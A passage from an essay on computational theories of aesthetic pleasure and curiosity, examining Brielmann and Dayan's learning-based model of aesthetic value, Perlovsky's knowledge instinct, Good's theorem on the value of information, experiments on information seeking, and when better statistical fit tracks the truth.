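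$$\mu_j(t+1)=\mu_j(t)+\alpha\,[s_j(t)-\mu_j(t)]$$

The value of the state itself is the reward it would earn on average from the stimuli the observer expects to meet in the long run. If $p^T$ is the distribution of those stimuli, this average is

$$V(t)=K-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^T\,\|\,X(t)\big)$$

where $K$ is a constant. As in the example of the bent coin, an average log-likelihood equals a constant minus a KL divergence. Aesthetic value is then a weighted sum of the immediate reward and the change in $V$ that the encounter brings about:

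$$A(t)=w_r\,r(t)+w_V\,[V(t+1)-V(t)]$$

Schmidhuber rewards a learner for compressing its past observations better, whereas Brielmann and Dayan reward it for becoming better prepared for what it still expects to see. In their account, an encounter that moves the learner's state away from that expected future counts as a loss, even if the learner has learned something accurate about the stimulus.

Suppose there is one feature, the state is centred at 0, the expected future is centred at 2, and both have a spread of 1. We set $k$ to zero and use natural logarithms. A stimulus at 0 is as easy as possible but produces no learning. A stimulus at 1.5 has 1.125 fewer units of ease. If the state moves a fifth of the way towards it, to 0.3, the divergence from the expected future falls from 2.00 to 1.445, a gain of 0.555. The last three columns give the total value when ease has a weight of 1 and learning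 has a weight of 1, 2 or 5.

| Stimulus | Ease | Learning | Value (weight 1) | Value (weight 2) | Value (weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.195 | 0.070 | 0.265 | 0.850 |
| 1 | −0.500 | 0.380 | −0.120 | 0.260 | 1.400 |
| 1.5 | −1.125 | 0.555 | −0.570 | −0.015 | 1.650 |
| 2 | −2.000 | 0.720 | −1.280 | −0.560 | 1.600 |
| 3 | −4.500 | 1.020 | −3.480 | −2.460 | 0.600 |

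An observer prefers the stimulus at 1.5 to the one at 0 if it weights learning more than about 2.03 times as heavily as ease. For all three weights, value rises and then falls with distance from the state. The more weight the observer gives to learning, the farther its favourite stimulus is from the state.

If only learning counted, the favourite would be at 10, far beyond anything the observer expects to see, because moving a fifth of the way to 10 brings the observer's state to exactly 2. An exaggerated example corrects the state fastest. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* (2023) describes another explanation for the appeal of exaggeration. V. S. Ramachandran and William Hirstein argued that caricature makes a thing harder to mistake for something else.

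### Repetition and boredom

The same case shows what happens when someone meets the stimulus at 1.5 again and again. Learning has a weight of 2 here.

| Encounter | Centre of the state beforehand | Ease | Learning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | −1.125 | 0.555 | −0.015 |
| 2nd | 0.30 | −0.720 | 0.379 | 0.038 |
| 3rd | 0.54 | −0.461 | 0.262 | 0.063 |
| 4th | 0.73 | −0.295 | 0.183 | 0.071 |
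| 5th | 0.89 | −0.189 | 0.129 | 0.070 |
| 10th | 1.30 | −0.020 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 20th | 1.48 | −0.000 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

At first, the gain in ease from each encounter with the stimulus outweighs the loss of future learning, so liking grows. After the fourth encounter, the loss is larger and liking declines. The final report on the project, DFG's *Developing a comprehensive model of aesthetic choice* (2023), says that a simple version of the model explains both why the mere-exposure effect occurs and its exact shape, in which liking grows only up to a certain number of encounters. Brielmann and Dayan suggest that the later decline is boredom.

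Some stimuli don't become boring in this way. With the same settings, a stimulus at 1 is most enjoyable the first time and loses value from then on, but one at 2, the centre of the expected future, gains value with every encounter because the observer keeps adapting to the stimuli they expect to meet. The model therefore suggests why people might tire of a tune but not of the sound of their own language.

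But boredom here is only the loss of a bonus, so the value of the stimulus at 1.5 falls towards zero and never below it. Once the observer has finished learning, and the state and the expected future are both centred at 2, a stimulus at 2 scores zero every time. Stimuli that vary as much as the observer expects reduce ease by at least half a unit on average, and in the long run the observer learns nothing from them. The observer would therefore do best to look at the most typical stimulus for ever, which is close to staying in the dark room.

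In a later conference talk, *A computational model of aesthetic value*, Brielmann says that the theory naturally accounts for exploration and boredom. It can do so while the observer has something left to learn. An experienced observer would keep exploring only if the expected future kept changing, but the 2021 version assumes that it is stable.

### Complexity and symmetry

If the feature in the example is complexity, the rise and fall in the first table is the inverted U that Daniel Berlyne described, with pleasure greatest at medium complexity. Symmetry can add to aesthetic value through ease, since one half of a symmetrical pattern can be predicted from the other.

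Brielmann and Dayan fitted the model to data from Pablo Tinio and Helmut Leder, who in 2009 asked people to rate the beauty of patterns from 1 to 7. The fitted model reproduces the average ratings by placing complex patterns, simple symmetrical ones and simple asymmetrical ones at different points along a single feature. But the feature has arbitrary units, and a modeller who is free to choose where to put three kinds of pattern can match many sets of averages.

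Tinio and Leder found that people rated complex patterns more highly after long exposure to simple ones, and simple patterns more highly after long exposure to complex ones. A theory based on ease alone predicts the opposite. The learning term can explain the result if the expected future lies between simple and complex patterns, because someone whose state has drifted towards one kind can then learn from the other.

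In the one-feature case, however, with the state moving a fifth of the way each time, this contrast appears in both directions only if learning weighs more than 6.25 times as much as ease. For liking to grow with repetition, as it did in the second table, learning must weigh less than about 2.8 times as much. Changing the learning rate moves both limits, but the two ranges never overlap. To get both results from this simple version, we have to assume that people weighed learning differently in the two kinds of experiment, or used the rating scale differently.

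### Predicting which dogs people like

Brielmann, Berentelg and Dayan (2024) tested the model on individuals in *Modelling individual aesthetic judgements over time*. They made 55 pictures of dogs with an algorithm that morphs one animal into another, and 59 people rated how much they liked each one. They took the features from the internal responses of image-recognition networks such as VGG-16. This avoids the arbitrary axis of the earlier fit, because the network places each picture without using anyone's ratings.

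The model's predictions had a median correlation of 0.65 with a person's trial-by-trial ratings, accounting for about 42% of the variation. Predictions based on the population's average ratings had a median correlation of 0.01.

That average was an easy baseline to beat because it can't be adjusted to the individual and works only where tastes agree. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* reports that shared taste accounts for 66% of the repeatable variation in ratings of faces, 29% for natural landscapes and 8% for artworks such as paintings. Given the correlation of 0.01 for the dogs, people seem to have agreed about them even less than they do about paintings. The average would have been much harder to beat on faces.

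The order of the pictures provides a more demanding test. In the model, each picture changes the state, which changes the value of the next picture. If liking depended only on the picture and the person's fixed taste, shuffling the trials would not change the predictions. Brielmann and colleagues found that the model explained on average 17% more variance with the true order than with simulated random orders.

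This is good evidence that ratings depend on what people have just seen, but it doesn't show that people enjoy learning. Even if $w_V$ is zero, the state still moves, and a dog that resembles the last few dogs becomes easier to process, so the order of the pictures would matter even if ease were the only source of value. Isolating the second term requires comparing the full model with a version that learns in the same way but has $w_V$ set to zero.

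Order effects could also come from people's rating habits. In *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments* (2019), each participant rated 40 paintings 20 times in random order, and the researchers measured how far the attractiveness of one painting pulled the next painting's rating towards it. *Continuous aesthetic judgment of image sequences* reports the opposite effect for pictures rated one at a time, with lower ratings tending to follow high ones. When people rated a sequence continuously, the first change in it raised their ratings for some time, and they chose sequences with plenty of change. In Brielmann and Dayan's model, the effect of order depends on how similar successive pictures are, so the model would gain support if a disliked picture made similar pictures more likeable, which a habit of copying or contrasting the last rating could not explain.

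Other researchers have predicted liking from visual features without assuming that ease or learning matters. Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues added up 13 features of paintings, such as contrast and blur, and predicted average preferences with a correlation of about 0.45. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, researchers took VGG-16, a network already trained to recognise objects, and trained it further to output people's ratings of art directly. In *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, a model based on visual features predicted how beautiful people found two films from moment to moment, and it generalised between the films and between viewers. Its predictions for other viewers were worse for *Loving Vincent* than for *Home*. Good predictions from a network's features are therefore weak support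 for any particular theory of why people like what they like.

### The cost of flexibility

Even with one feature, a modeller can adjust the starting state and its spread, the learning rate, the expected future and the two weights. If one person likes high values of the feature and another likes low ones, the modeller can place their expected futures on opposite sides of the same state. That may correctly explain their tastes, or it may only redescribe them.

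Doubling the weight on learning has nearly the same effect on a first encounter as doubling the distance to the expected future. In the example, the stimulus at 0.5 has a value of 0.265 with a weight of 2 and a future at 2, and 0.255 with a weight of 4 and a future at 1. First impressions therefore can't reliably distinguish someone who cares a lot about learning from someone who expects a very different future. Repeated encounters help, because with the future at 1, the stimulus at 1.5 lies beyond the target and its value never rises above zero.

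One might try to calculate the weights instead of fitting them, since both terms are log-likelihoods, one for the present stimulus and one for an average future stimulus. If an observer expected $n$ further encounters and would learn nothing else, each improvement would apply to all $n$, so learning should weigh $n$ times as much as ease. The two terms would then add up to the total log-likelihood of everything the observer sees from now on. But for $n=100$ the favourite stimulus would be at 8, eight spreads away from the state, which is hard to believe anyone would enjoy. Real observers go on learning, so a single lesson should count for less than this, but how much less depends on everything else they will see.

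A theory with one term can be adjusted less to fit the data. In *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal*, beim Graben (2024) uses a single term, measuring the value of a stimulus by its effect on the observer's beliefs. His model agrees qualitatively with ratings of how pleasant people find cadences, the chord progressions that end a phrase in Western music. Qualitative agreement is a looser test than predicting each person's ratings.

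Adding the terms also assumes that ease and learning contribute to the same feeling. Schmidhuber treats them separately, as beauty and interest, and people call some things interesting but ugly. *Beauty, the feeling*, a survey of remembered experiences, found that surprise and the desire to understand were uncorrelated with feeling beauty, whereas pleasure mattered. The experiences were typically active and social, like a family holiday, and few people mentioned art. This is evidence against learning contributing much to beauty, though people may learn from an experience without having wanted to understand it. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* states that the model was not meant to cover pleasures that are not mainly sensory, such as the plot of a novel.

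An experimenter could make the model less flexible by controlling what people expect to see later. Two groups could look at the same patterns, after one had learned that complex patterns would follow and the other that simple ones would. If the learning term is right, their tastes should differ from the first pattern on, while both groups are still seeing the same patterns. The ease term predicts no difference until the groups see different patterns.

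## The view that no single measure of fit is pursued

Theories that start with one quantity tend to end up with more. Brielmann and Dayan use two terms to predict which dogs people like, and Chater and Loewenstein's formula for the pleasure of learning has three. A sceptic can take this as a sign that there is no single quantity to find. Most sceptics accept that people like to know things, but doubt that one measure of fit, such as likelihood or information, describes what people want when they look for knowledge, let alone when they turn it down.

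### Fitting without wanting

Perlovsky argues for the drive partly by claiming that every learning algorithm improves some match between its models and its data. In *Language, Emotions, and Cultures* (2011), he calls the knowledge instinct the "psychological interpretation" of that mechanism. Because $L$ rises steadily, he says that his own algorithm enjoys learning.

A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to sales figures also meets this description. If it finds the line in small steps that each raise the likelihood $L$, then by this standard it has the instinct and feels pleasure until it reaches the best line. Anyone who finds that absurd has to name something other than a rising $L$ that a brain has and the spreadsheet lacks.

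Levine and Perlovsky compare the mind with a particle in physics, which moves as if its purpose were to minimise a certain mathematical expression. Physicists can also calculate the particle's path from the forces acting on it at each moment. Levine and Perlovsky hold that causes and purposes are equivalent in the mind too, and they call this a revolutionary principle. But if the two descriptions are equivalent, describing a mind by its purpose adds nothing to what we already know from the mechanics of learning.

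Psychologists have had a larger argument of this kind about Bayesian models, which explain perception and judgement as good statistical inference. In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that many such models derive behaviour from the structure of the environment and leave out how the mind represents or computes anything, much as behaviourism did. In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis added that modellers can adjust their assumptions after seeing the data, and seldom compare their models with non-Bayesian ones.

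Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to make everyday predictions, such as how much a film would earn in total, given its takings so far. The typical answers were close to those of an ideal statistician who knew the true distribution of takings. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei then showed that the answers would look much the same if each person remembered only a couple of films, because pooling many people's guesses recovers the distribution even if none of them knows it.

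Griffiths, Chater and two colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that a Bayesian model describes the problem a mind faces and what a good solution would look like. It doesn't imply that people solve the problem perfectly, and researchers test particular models, not the whole framework. This is a fair defence of Bayesian psychology, but it doesn't give Perlovsky the support he needs, because knowing what problem vision solves doesn't tell us that anybody wants to solve it.

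A better reply is to look for behaviour that only a motive would produce. A hungry animal will climb a fence, learn a new route and put up with some pain to get to food, whereas a marble never climbs out of one bowl to reach a deeper one. If people and animals make similar efforts to gain knowledge that brings them nothing else, the comparison with the marble fails.

### The price of thinking

People also have an opposing drive to save mental effort, which Levine and Perlovsky illustrate with a brain-imaging study. Participants started with £50 and chose between a sure amount and a gamble. Most took the sure option when the experimenters described it as keeping £20, and gambled when they described it as losing £30, although both meant ending up with £20. A minority resisted the wording. They had more activity in two frontal regions, one of which detects conflict, while the majority had more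 in the amygdala, which is involved in basic emotions. Levine and Perlovsky link the frontal activity to a stronger drive to know, but the minority may instead have been quicker at subtraction.

*Drive for Creativity* tries to reconcile the two drives by treating rules of thumb as a store of cultural knowledge that the knowledge instinct originally produced. That may explain where the rules come from, but not why someone follows one when a minute's thought would give a better answer.

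Levine and Perlovsky also suggest that a suitable utility function could bring the drives close together. The simplest would subtract effort from the gain in fit. In the earlier four-signal example, six steps of learning raised log $L$ by 6.68. If the effort of each step counts as 0.5, the net gain is 3.68. But the second step adds only 0.04, so a creature that stopped when a step's effort outweighed its gain would never reach the large gains at the end. If the effort of each step counts as 1.2, the total is 7.2 and the creature does better not to start. How much the creature learns therefore depends on how heavily effort is weighted, which no measure of fit can determine.

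The network they sketch for the brain accepts a category as soon as the match between expectation and input exceeds a threshold, which they call vigilance, rather than maximising fit. If the match falls short, the network keeps searching. Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for this kind of rule, which stops the search at the first option that is good enough. When vigilance is low, the network accepts broad categories and simple rules. They expect vigilance to differ between people, and between areas of one person's life.

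The best evidence that thinking feels unpleasant comes from *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024), which combined 170 studies that used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how a task felt. Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect* puts the total at 358 tasks and 4,670 people. Tasks that took more mental effort were more frustrating, with a coefficient of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96), and the characteristics of the task made no clear difference to this association.

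Grund, Roelle and Schmid, in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, consider it premature to infer that mental effort is inherently aversive. One reason for caution is that the questionnaire has an item for frustration but none for enjoyment, so it can't show when someone finds a chess problem both frustrating and enjoyable. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, changes in effort and in discomfort during a memory task had a correlation of 0.46, which leaves most of the variation in each unexplained. Discomfort, but not effort, predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task. According to *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, people feel bad about effort that a task demands and good about effort that they choose to give.

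Still, the dislike of mental effort can be strong. *Bumpy ride ahead* describes an experiment by Vogel and colleagues in which participants accepted some pain to avoid a mental task. Disliking the effort doesn't rule out a drive to know, just as disliking cooking doesn't rule out hunger, and it hardly affects perception, which takes no noticeable effort. But someone who wants to know and also wants to avoid effort won't maximise fit when doing so takes work.

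### What free information is worth

Some information takes no work. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, on average, free information never makes a decision worse:

$$\Big\langle \max_a \,\langle U(a,s)\rangle_{s\mid o}\Big\rangle_{o}\;\ge\;\max_a\,\langle U(a,s)\rangle_{s}$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ is the state of the world, $U$ is how good the outcome is for the person, and $o$ is what they might observe before acting. The left-hand side is the expected utility of choosing the best action after observing $o$, and the right-hand side is the expected utility of the best action chosen without observing it. The inequality holds because, whatever the person observes, they can still do what they would have done without looking, so their best action afterwards has at least as high an expected utility under their new beliefs. Averaging over the possible observations preserves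 the inequality.

Suppose someone draws a coin from the bag of red and blue bent coins and wins £1 for naming its colour. They may watch some tosses first.

| Tosses watched | Information about the colour (bits) | Expected prize (pence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 90 |

The second toss gives the person information but doesn't raise their expected winnings. If it agrees with the first, they keep their guess and are more confident of it. If it disagrees, red and blue are equally likely again, so the person may as well keep their first guess. The second toss is useful only if there may be a third.

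Good's theorem explains a lot of curiosity without a separate drive to know. A rat that wants only food, safety and company has reason to explore a new cage, because it may find food or a way out. But the theorem gives information zero value when nothing the creature could learn would change what it does. So evidence for a separate drive has to come from creatures seeking information they cannot use.

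The theorem also requires the person to update their beliefs correctly, be free to ignore what they learn, and care about beliefs only as a guide to action. People often care about their beliefs for other reasons too.

### Facts people would rather not know

In *Information Avoidance* (2017), Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein reviewed these failures. Investors, for example, check their portfolios less often when the market has fallen. In an experiment by Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff, participants could pay to avoid having their blood tested for herpes. They were three times as likely to pay to avoid the test for type 2, the more feared virus, as the test for type 1. Yet a positive result would have been useful, at least to their partners.

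Others avoid facts that would make them feel obliged to act differently. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. The choice also affected how much a stranger got, and people could click for free to find out whether taking the $6 would leave the stranger with $5 or $1. Almost half didn't click, which let them take the larger sum without feeling selfish.

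These cases are hard to explain if people pursue only information. Expected information gain is never negative, so someone who wanted only information might be indifferent to a blood test but would never pay to avoid one. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* accounts for avoidance by giving curiosity a negative weight. In a simulation with two options, one that never gave a reward and one that gave a reward half the time, the agent with this weight stayed with whichever option it chose first. This resembles the behaviour of people who cling to what they know. But if the weight on information can be positive or negative, the formula no longer predicts that anyone will seek information.

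People also want facts that are no use to them. Perlovsky and colleagues ask whether curiosity about tabloids improves readers' mental representations or serves some other drive, and they leave the question open. Tabloid readers do learn about celebrities, so it's hard to see why the case should be doubtful if $L$ is the only measure. The doubt makes sense only if some knowledge counts for more than other knowledge.

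In *How People Decide What They Want to Know* (2020), Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein propose that people estimate how a piece of information will affect their actions, their feelings and their understanding of the world, and then combine the three estimates. A person may skip a blood test because the distress they expect outweighs the other two estimates. Only the third estimate has much to do with fit, and people may differ in how much weight they give it.

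A defender of the knowledge instinct can accept all this and reply that the drive is real but other drives often outweigh it. People who turn down a test result may still want to know it, just as people on a diet turn down cake they want. This position is sensible, but much weaker than the claim that a mind maximises one quantity. It also makes avoidance hard to use as evidence for either side, because a strong drive outweighed by fear looks the same from outside as no drive at all.

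### Which truths matter

The philosopher Ernest Sosa points out that someone at the beach could scoop up a handful of sand and count the grains. They would learn something nobody knew before, but hardly anyone would think it worth knowing, and likelihood doesn't measure whether a truth is worth knowing.

Suppose an animal crosses a lawn every day, and on one day in a hundred there is a snake in the grass. A model that predicted the snake perfectly would reduce the animal's surprise by an average of 0.08 bits per crossing. A model that predicted the position of each of a thousand blades of grass slightly better, by 0.01 bits per blade, would reduce it by 10 bits. If the animal could remember only one of these models and was driven to maximise likelihood, it would learn the model of the grass, and the snake would eventually bite it.

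In 2006 Perlovsky called the single measure of similarity "a great simplification", and wrote that people don't maximise it uniformly over everything they know. Physicists who get a measurement that conflicts with the conservation of energy will doubt the measurement before they doubt the law. Moral, political and religious ideas can also matter more to people than what they see. He suggested that valued concepts behave like instincts, each with its own emotions that reflect how well other concepts agree with it. The number of aesthetic emotions would then be practically uncountable.

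He also considered a simpler method, in which the weight $r(h)$ in the formula for $L$ reflects the cultural value of a concept as well as how many signals belong to it. With such weights, the sum is no longer the likelihood, and the animal's predictions get worse. If the animal raises the weight of its snake model from 1% to 50% because snakes matter, it expects snakes far more often than it meets them, and its average surprise about whether there is a snake rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

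Decision theorists would leave the probability at 1% and put the importance into the utilities. If a bite is a thousand times as bad as a detour, a 1% chance of a snake is reason enough to walk round the lawn. The animal can then aim for accuracy alone in its beliefs, and Good's theorem gives the value of finding out more. This is the best answer to the objection, but it assumes that the animal already has a model of snakes. When memory and attention are limited, there must be some criterion for which models to build, and utility is a better one than likelihood.

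Perlovsky gives a similar answer in *Science and Religion* (2010). Since a hungry animal notices food first, he concludes that we "preferentially understand what we need at every moment". If fear works as hunger does, this would keep the animal's attention on snakes rather than grass. It also means that the other instincts determine the topic, and the knowledge instinct only improves the model of it. Someone who reads about black holes after dinner has no bodily need that would determine the topic, so what determines it in their case remains an open question.

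### Monkeys that want to know early

Two experiments offered information that couldn't change the outcome. In the first, reported in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009), two thirsty macaques chose between two coloured targets on a screen by looking at one. Whichever target a monkey chose, it got a large or a small drink of water a few seconds later, with equal probability. After one colour, a symbol appeared whose shape showed how large the drink would be, but after the other the same symbols appeared at random. Within a few days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

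The monkeys might have used the warning to get their mouths ready. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which another symbol, always informative, appeared 1.5 seconds before the water on every trial. The monkeys could now prepare whichever option they chose, but they still preferred to be told at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choice too.

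The researchers also recorded from 47 neurons that they believed release dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to learn about rewards. These neurons fired more when a symbol signalled a large drink, and also when a target signalled that information was coming. The second effect was modest. A randomly chosen response to the informative target was larger than a randomly chosen response to the other target about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference. Because the researchers had selected neurons that responded to water, the result shows that some neurons respond to both water and information, but not how many.

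This is good evidence that information can act as a reward, but it doesn't support any particular formula. The water reveals the size of the drink anyway, so the informative colour only lets the monkeys know it sooner. A creature that minimised surprise would also choose that colour, because its total surprise would be 1 bit, all from the symbol, instead of 2 bits, one from the meaningless symbol and one from the water. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say that they don't mean information in the mathematical sense.

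The monkeys may also have sought early news for the pleasure of anticipating a reward, rather than for knowledge. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and good news brings a pleasure of anticipation worth 3 while bad news brings a disappointment worth 1. Early news is then worth +1 on average. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops an explanation of this kind and notes that birds will give up some of their reward for advance information. *The value of what's to come* supports it with brain scans of people, in which activity in one frontal region tracked the pleasure of anticipation separately from the value of the reward. The recordings in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* fit both this explanation and a desire for knowledge.

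Savouring is a weaker explanation when prospects are bad, because there is little to look forward to. In *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, people who faced a lottery were more curious when the outcome was more uncertain, whether they stood to gain or lose. They were also less happy, so they may have wanted relief from not knowing. *To know or not to know?* reports that monkeys, too, want information more when they are more uncertain.

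Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suspect that the preference for information is useful outside the laboratory. An animal learns faster if a signal soon after an action shows that the action worked, because the animal doesn't have to wait for the reward itself. A brain that learns in this way depends on such signals, yet the standard models of dopamine assign them no value, and one popular version predicts an aversion to them. If this is right, Good's theorem applies to the animal's whole life, because a general habit of seeking information helps the animal even though information about the next drink has no use in the experiment.

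### Shocks for magic tricks

The second experiment, reported in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (Lau, Ozono and colleagues, 2020), tested whether people would risk electric shocks to satisfy their curiosity or get food. Participants, who had eaten nothing for at least two hours, saw videos of magic tricks and pictures of food, and rated how curious they were about each trick or how much they wanted each snack. A wheel of fortune then showed the odds of a gamble, which they could accept or decline. If they won, they could learn the secret of the trick or receive the snack after the session, but if they lost, they could receive shocks at a strength they had each found uncomfortable but not painful. The chance of losing ranged from one in six to five in six.

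Participants gambled less as the risk of a shock rose, and more when they were more curious. Among the first 32, each unit of rated curiosity multiplied the odds of accepting by 3.2, and each unit of appetite by 3.1. Curiosity might have made people underestimate the danger, so Lau and colleagues asked another 29 participants to estimate their chances on every trial. Curious people gambled more but did not estimate their chances differently.

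A further 61 people did the task in a scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of tricks. Parts of the striatum, a region involved in reward, were more active when people accepted a gamble than when they declined, and the pattern was much the same for curiosity and food. Appetite had the stronger effect on choices this time, perhaps because the preparations for the scan had made people hungrier. Lau and colleagues caution that the striatum does more than process reward. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* similarly warns that, although choosing to look at pictures of death and violence engaged reward regions, this doesn't prove that people found it rewarding.

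Nobody got a shock, but 89% of the participants who were asked rated their expectation of one at 3 or more out of 5. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, report other studies in which people paid for useless information or asked for information that upset them. Together, these studies show behaviour that the marble lacks, and they are the strongest reply to the sceptics. People accept risks for an answer as they do for food. Good's theorem can't explain why they would risk a shock to learn the secret of a card trick unless they expected to use the secret.

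We can't tell from the choices what the participants were measuring when they rated their curiosity. Learning the answer to a trivia question or the secret of a magic trick slightly improves a person's model of something, but Lau and colleagues didn't try to estimate by how much. Evolution could have produced a general liking for answers because answers are useful on average, just as it produced a liking for sweet things. A creature with that liking would risk an electric shock to learn the secret of a trick without computing a likelihood, and it still wouldn't bother to count most grains of sand.

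## Does a better-fitting model correspond better to the world?

Perlovsky's $L$, compression and model evidence all measure how well a model fits the data, but the drive is supposed to aim at correspondence with the world that produced the data. For example, the people who risked a shock to learn the secret of a magic trick presumably wanted to know how the magician had really done it, yet a false explanation that matched everything they saw would have fitted the data just as well. Perlovsky defines similarity to signals and then describes harmony with the world, without commenting on the change.

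### When fit leads to the truth

Statisticians have worked out when this step is valid. Suppose a process with distribution $p$ produces the data $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and a candidate model gives them probabilities $q$. As the data accumulate, the model's average log-likelihood settles down to a fixed value:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(x_i)\;\longrightarrow\;-H(p)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

As with the bent coin, only the KL divergence differs between candidates, so if the true process is itself a candidate, its divergence is zero and maximum likelihood finds it. Statisticians call this property consistency. It requires that the candidates include the truth, that they make different predictions, and that the data are plentiful and representative. (It also requires some technical conditions, which rule out the bell curve that shrinks onto a single signal.)

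It can take many tosses for the correct model to fit best. Suppose the candidate models for the bent coin, which lands heads 80% of the time, give heads probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. One of the wrong models fits best 32% of the time after ten tosses, 13% of the time after 100, and about 0.01% of the time after 1,000.

### Too few data, or no true candidate

Suppose instead that the learner may choose any probability of heads and has seen only two tosses. Both will be heads 64% of the time, and the best-fitting model then gives heads a probability of 1. Its likelihood is 1, but its divergence from the coin is infinite because it rules out tails. If the learner had kept assuming a fair coin, the model would have fitted the two tosses less well, but its divergence would have been only 0.28 bits per toss.

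The simplest remedy for this danger is more data, but penalties for adjustable parameters and priors also reduce it. For example, a learner whose prior treated every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely would give the next head a probability of 0.75, which is only 0.01 bits short.

More data won't lead the learner to the truth if the truth is not among the candidates. The economist Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood then converges on the candidate with the least KL divergence from the truth, which can have quite the wrong structure. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, but the learner considers only models in which each toss is independent of the last. The learner will become ever more certain that the coin is fair, and its surprise will stay at one bit per toss, although every toss is perfectly predictable. It can't detect this by comparing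 the candidates' likelihoods, and would have to look for a pattern in its errors.

A mind that sorts things into kinds can make better predictions even as its number of kinds gets further from the truth. Imagine a plant with one kind of leaf, equally likely to have any length up to 10 centimetres, and an observer who represents each kind of thing by a bell curve, as Perlovsky usually does. With one bell curve, the average log-likelihood is 0.25 bits per leaf below that of the true distribution. Using two curves, one for short leaves and one for long, reduces the gap to at most 0.16 bits. After about 45 leaves, the improvement typically outweighs even Akaike's penalty for the three extra parameters, so the observer concludes that the plant has two kinds of leaf. With more leaves, three kinds will fit better still.

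### Different models with the same predictions

Sometimes one of the candidate models is true, but the data can't show which. Suppose someone hears only the results of a series of coin tosses. In one model, a person tosses a fair coin. In another, the person draws a coin from the bag of red and blue bent coins before each toss and puts it back afterwards. Both models give heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, so their likelihoods stay equal however long the series lasts.

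The same difficulty arises constantly in vision. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues explain in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* that many three-dimensional scenes could have produced the flat image on the retina, and that their likelihoods will often be equal. The visual system chooses between them using assumptions, such as that light comes from above. A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, but a dent lit from below would produce the same image, so likelihood alone can't explain why we see the bump. If the assumption about light is true, as it may well be, it brings the model closer to the world without improving the fit to this image.

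Philosophers call this underdetermination of theory by evidence. One response is that if two models always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter which is true. Bas van Fraassen holds a version of this view. He thinks science aims only at theories that are right about what people can observe. But models that make the same predictions about one kind of data often make different predictions about another. If someone tosses the same coin twice after each draw, the probability of two heads is 0.34 under the bag model and 0.25 under the fair-coin model.

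Actions can separate models too. A falling barometer usually precedes a storm. Someone who watches barometers and storms can fit the data equally well with a model in which low readings cause storms, because any joint distribution of two variables can be factored in either order:

$$p(\text{reading})\,p(\text{storm}\mid\text{reading})=p(\text{storm})\,p(\text{reading}\mid\text{storm})$$

The models differ only in what they predict would happen if somebody forced the needle down with a finger. A drive that rewarded only fit to the readings would give a learner no reason to try this. If two models made the same predictions for every possible observation and action, no evidence could distinguish them, and a learner could prefer one only for some other reason, such as simplicity.

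### Data the learner has selected

Agents choose which data they collect, and this can stop them from correcting a false model. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time, and diners keep going back as long as they have had at least as many good meals there as bad ones. A quarter of diners will eventually stop going for good. A fifth of all diners stop after a bad first meal, and another 5% stop later, when their bad meals outnumber their good ones. Each of these diners has had mostly bad meals, so the model that best fits their experience is that the restaurant is poor.

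The opposite mistake is soon corrected, because a diner who has a lucky first meal at a restaurant that is good only 20% of the time will go back and find out. So the diners' errors don't cancel out, and collecting opinions from thousands of them would still make good restaurants look worse than they are. The creature in the dark room is an extreme case, because its model fits ample data perfectly but those data represent nothing outside the room.

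The remedy is to look sometimes where the present model expects to find nothing good.

### Which measure of correspondence?

So far, we have measured the distance between a model and the truth by KL divergence, the measure that goes with likelihood, but there are other measures. A scoring rule scores a forecaster on the stated probability and what happens. It is proper if forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe. The logarithmic score, which is the surprise of the outcome, is proper. So is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

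Every proper score ranks a perfect forecaster first, but they can disagree about imperfect ones. Suppose it rains on 10% of days, with no pattern. One forecaster always gives rain a probability of 1% and another always gives it 25%. These are their average scores, and lower is better in both columns:

| Probability given to rain | Average surprise (bits) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the truth) | 0.469 | 0.090 |
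| 1% | 0.677 | 0.098 |
| 25% | 0.574 | 0.113 |

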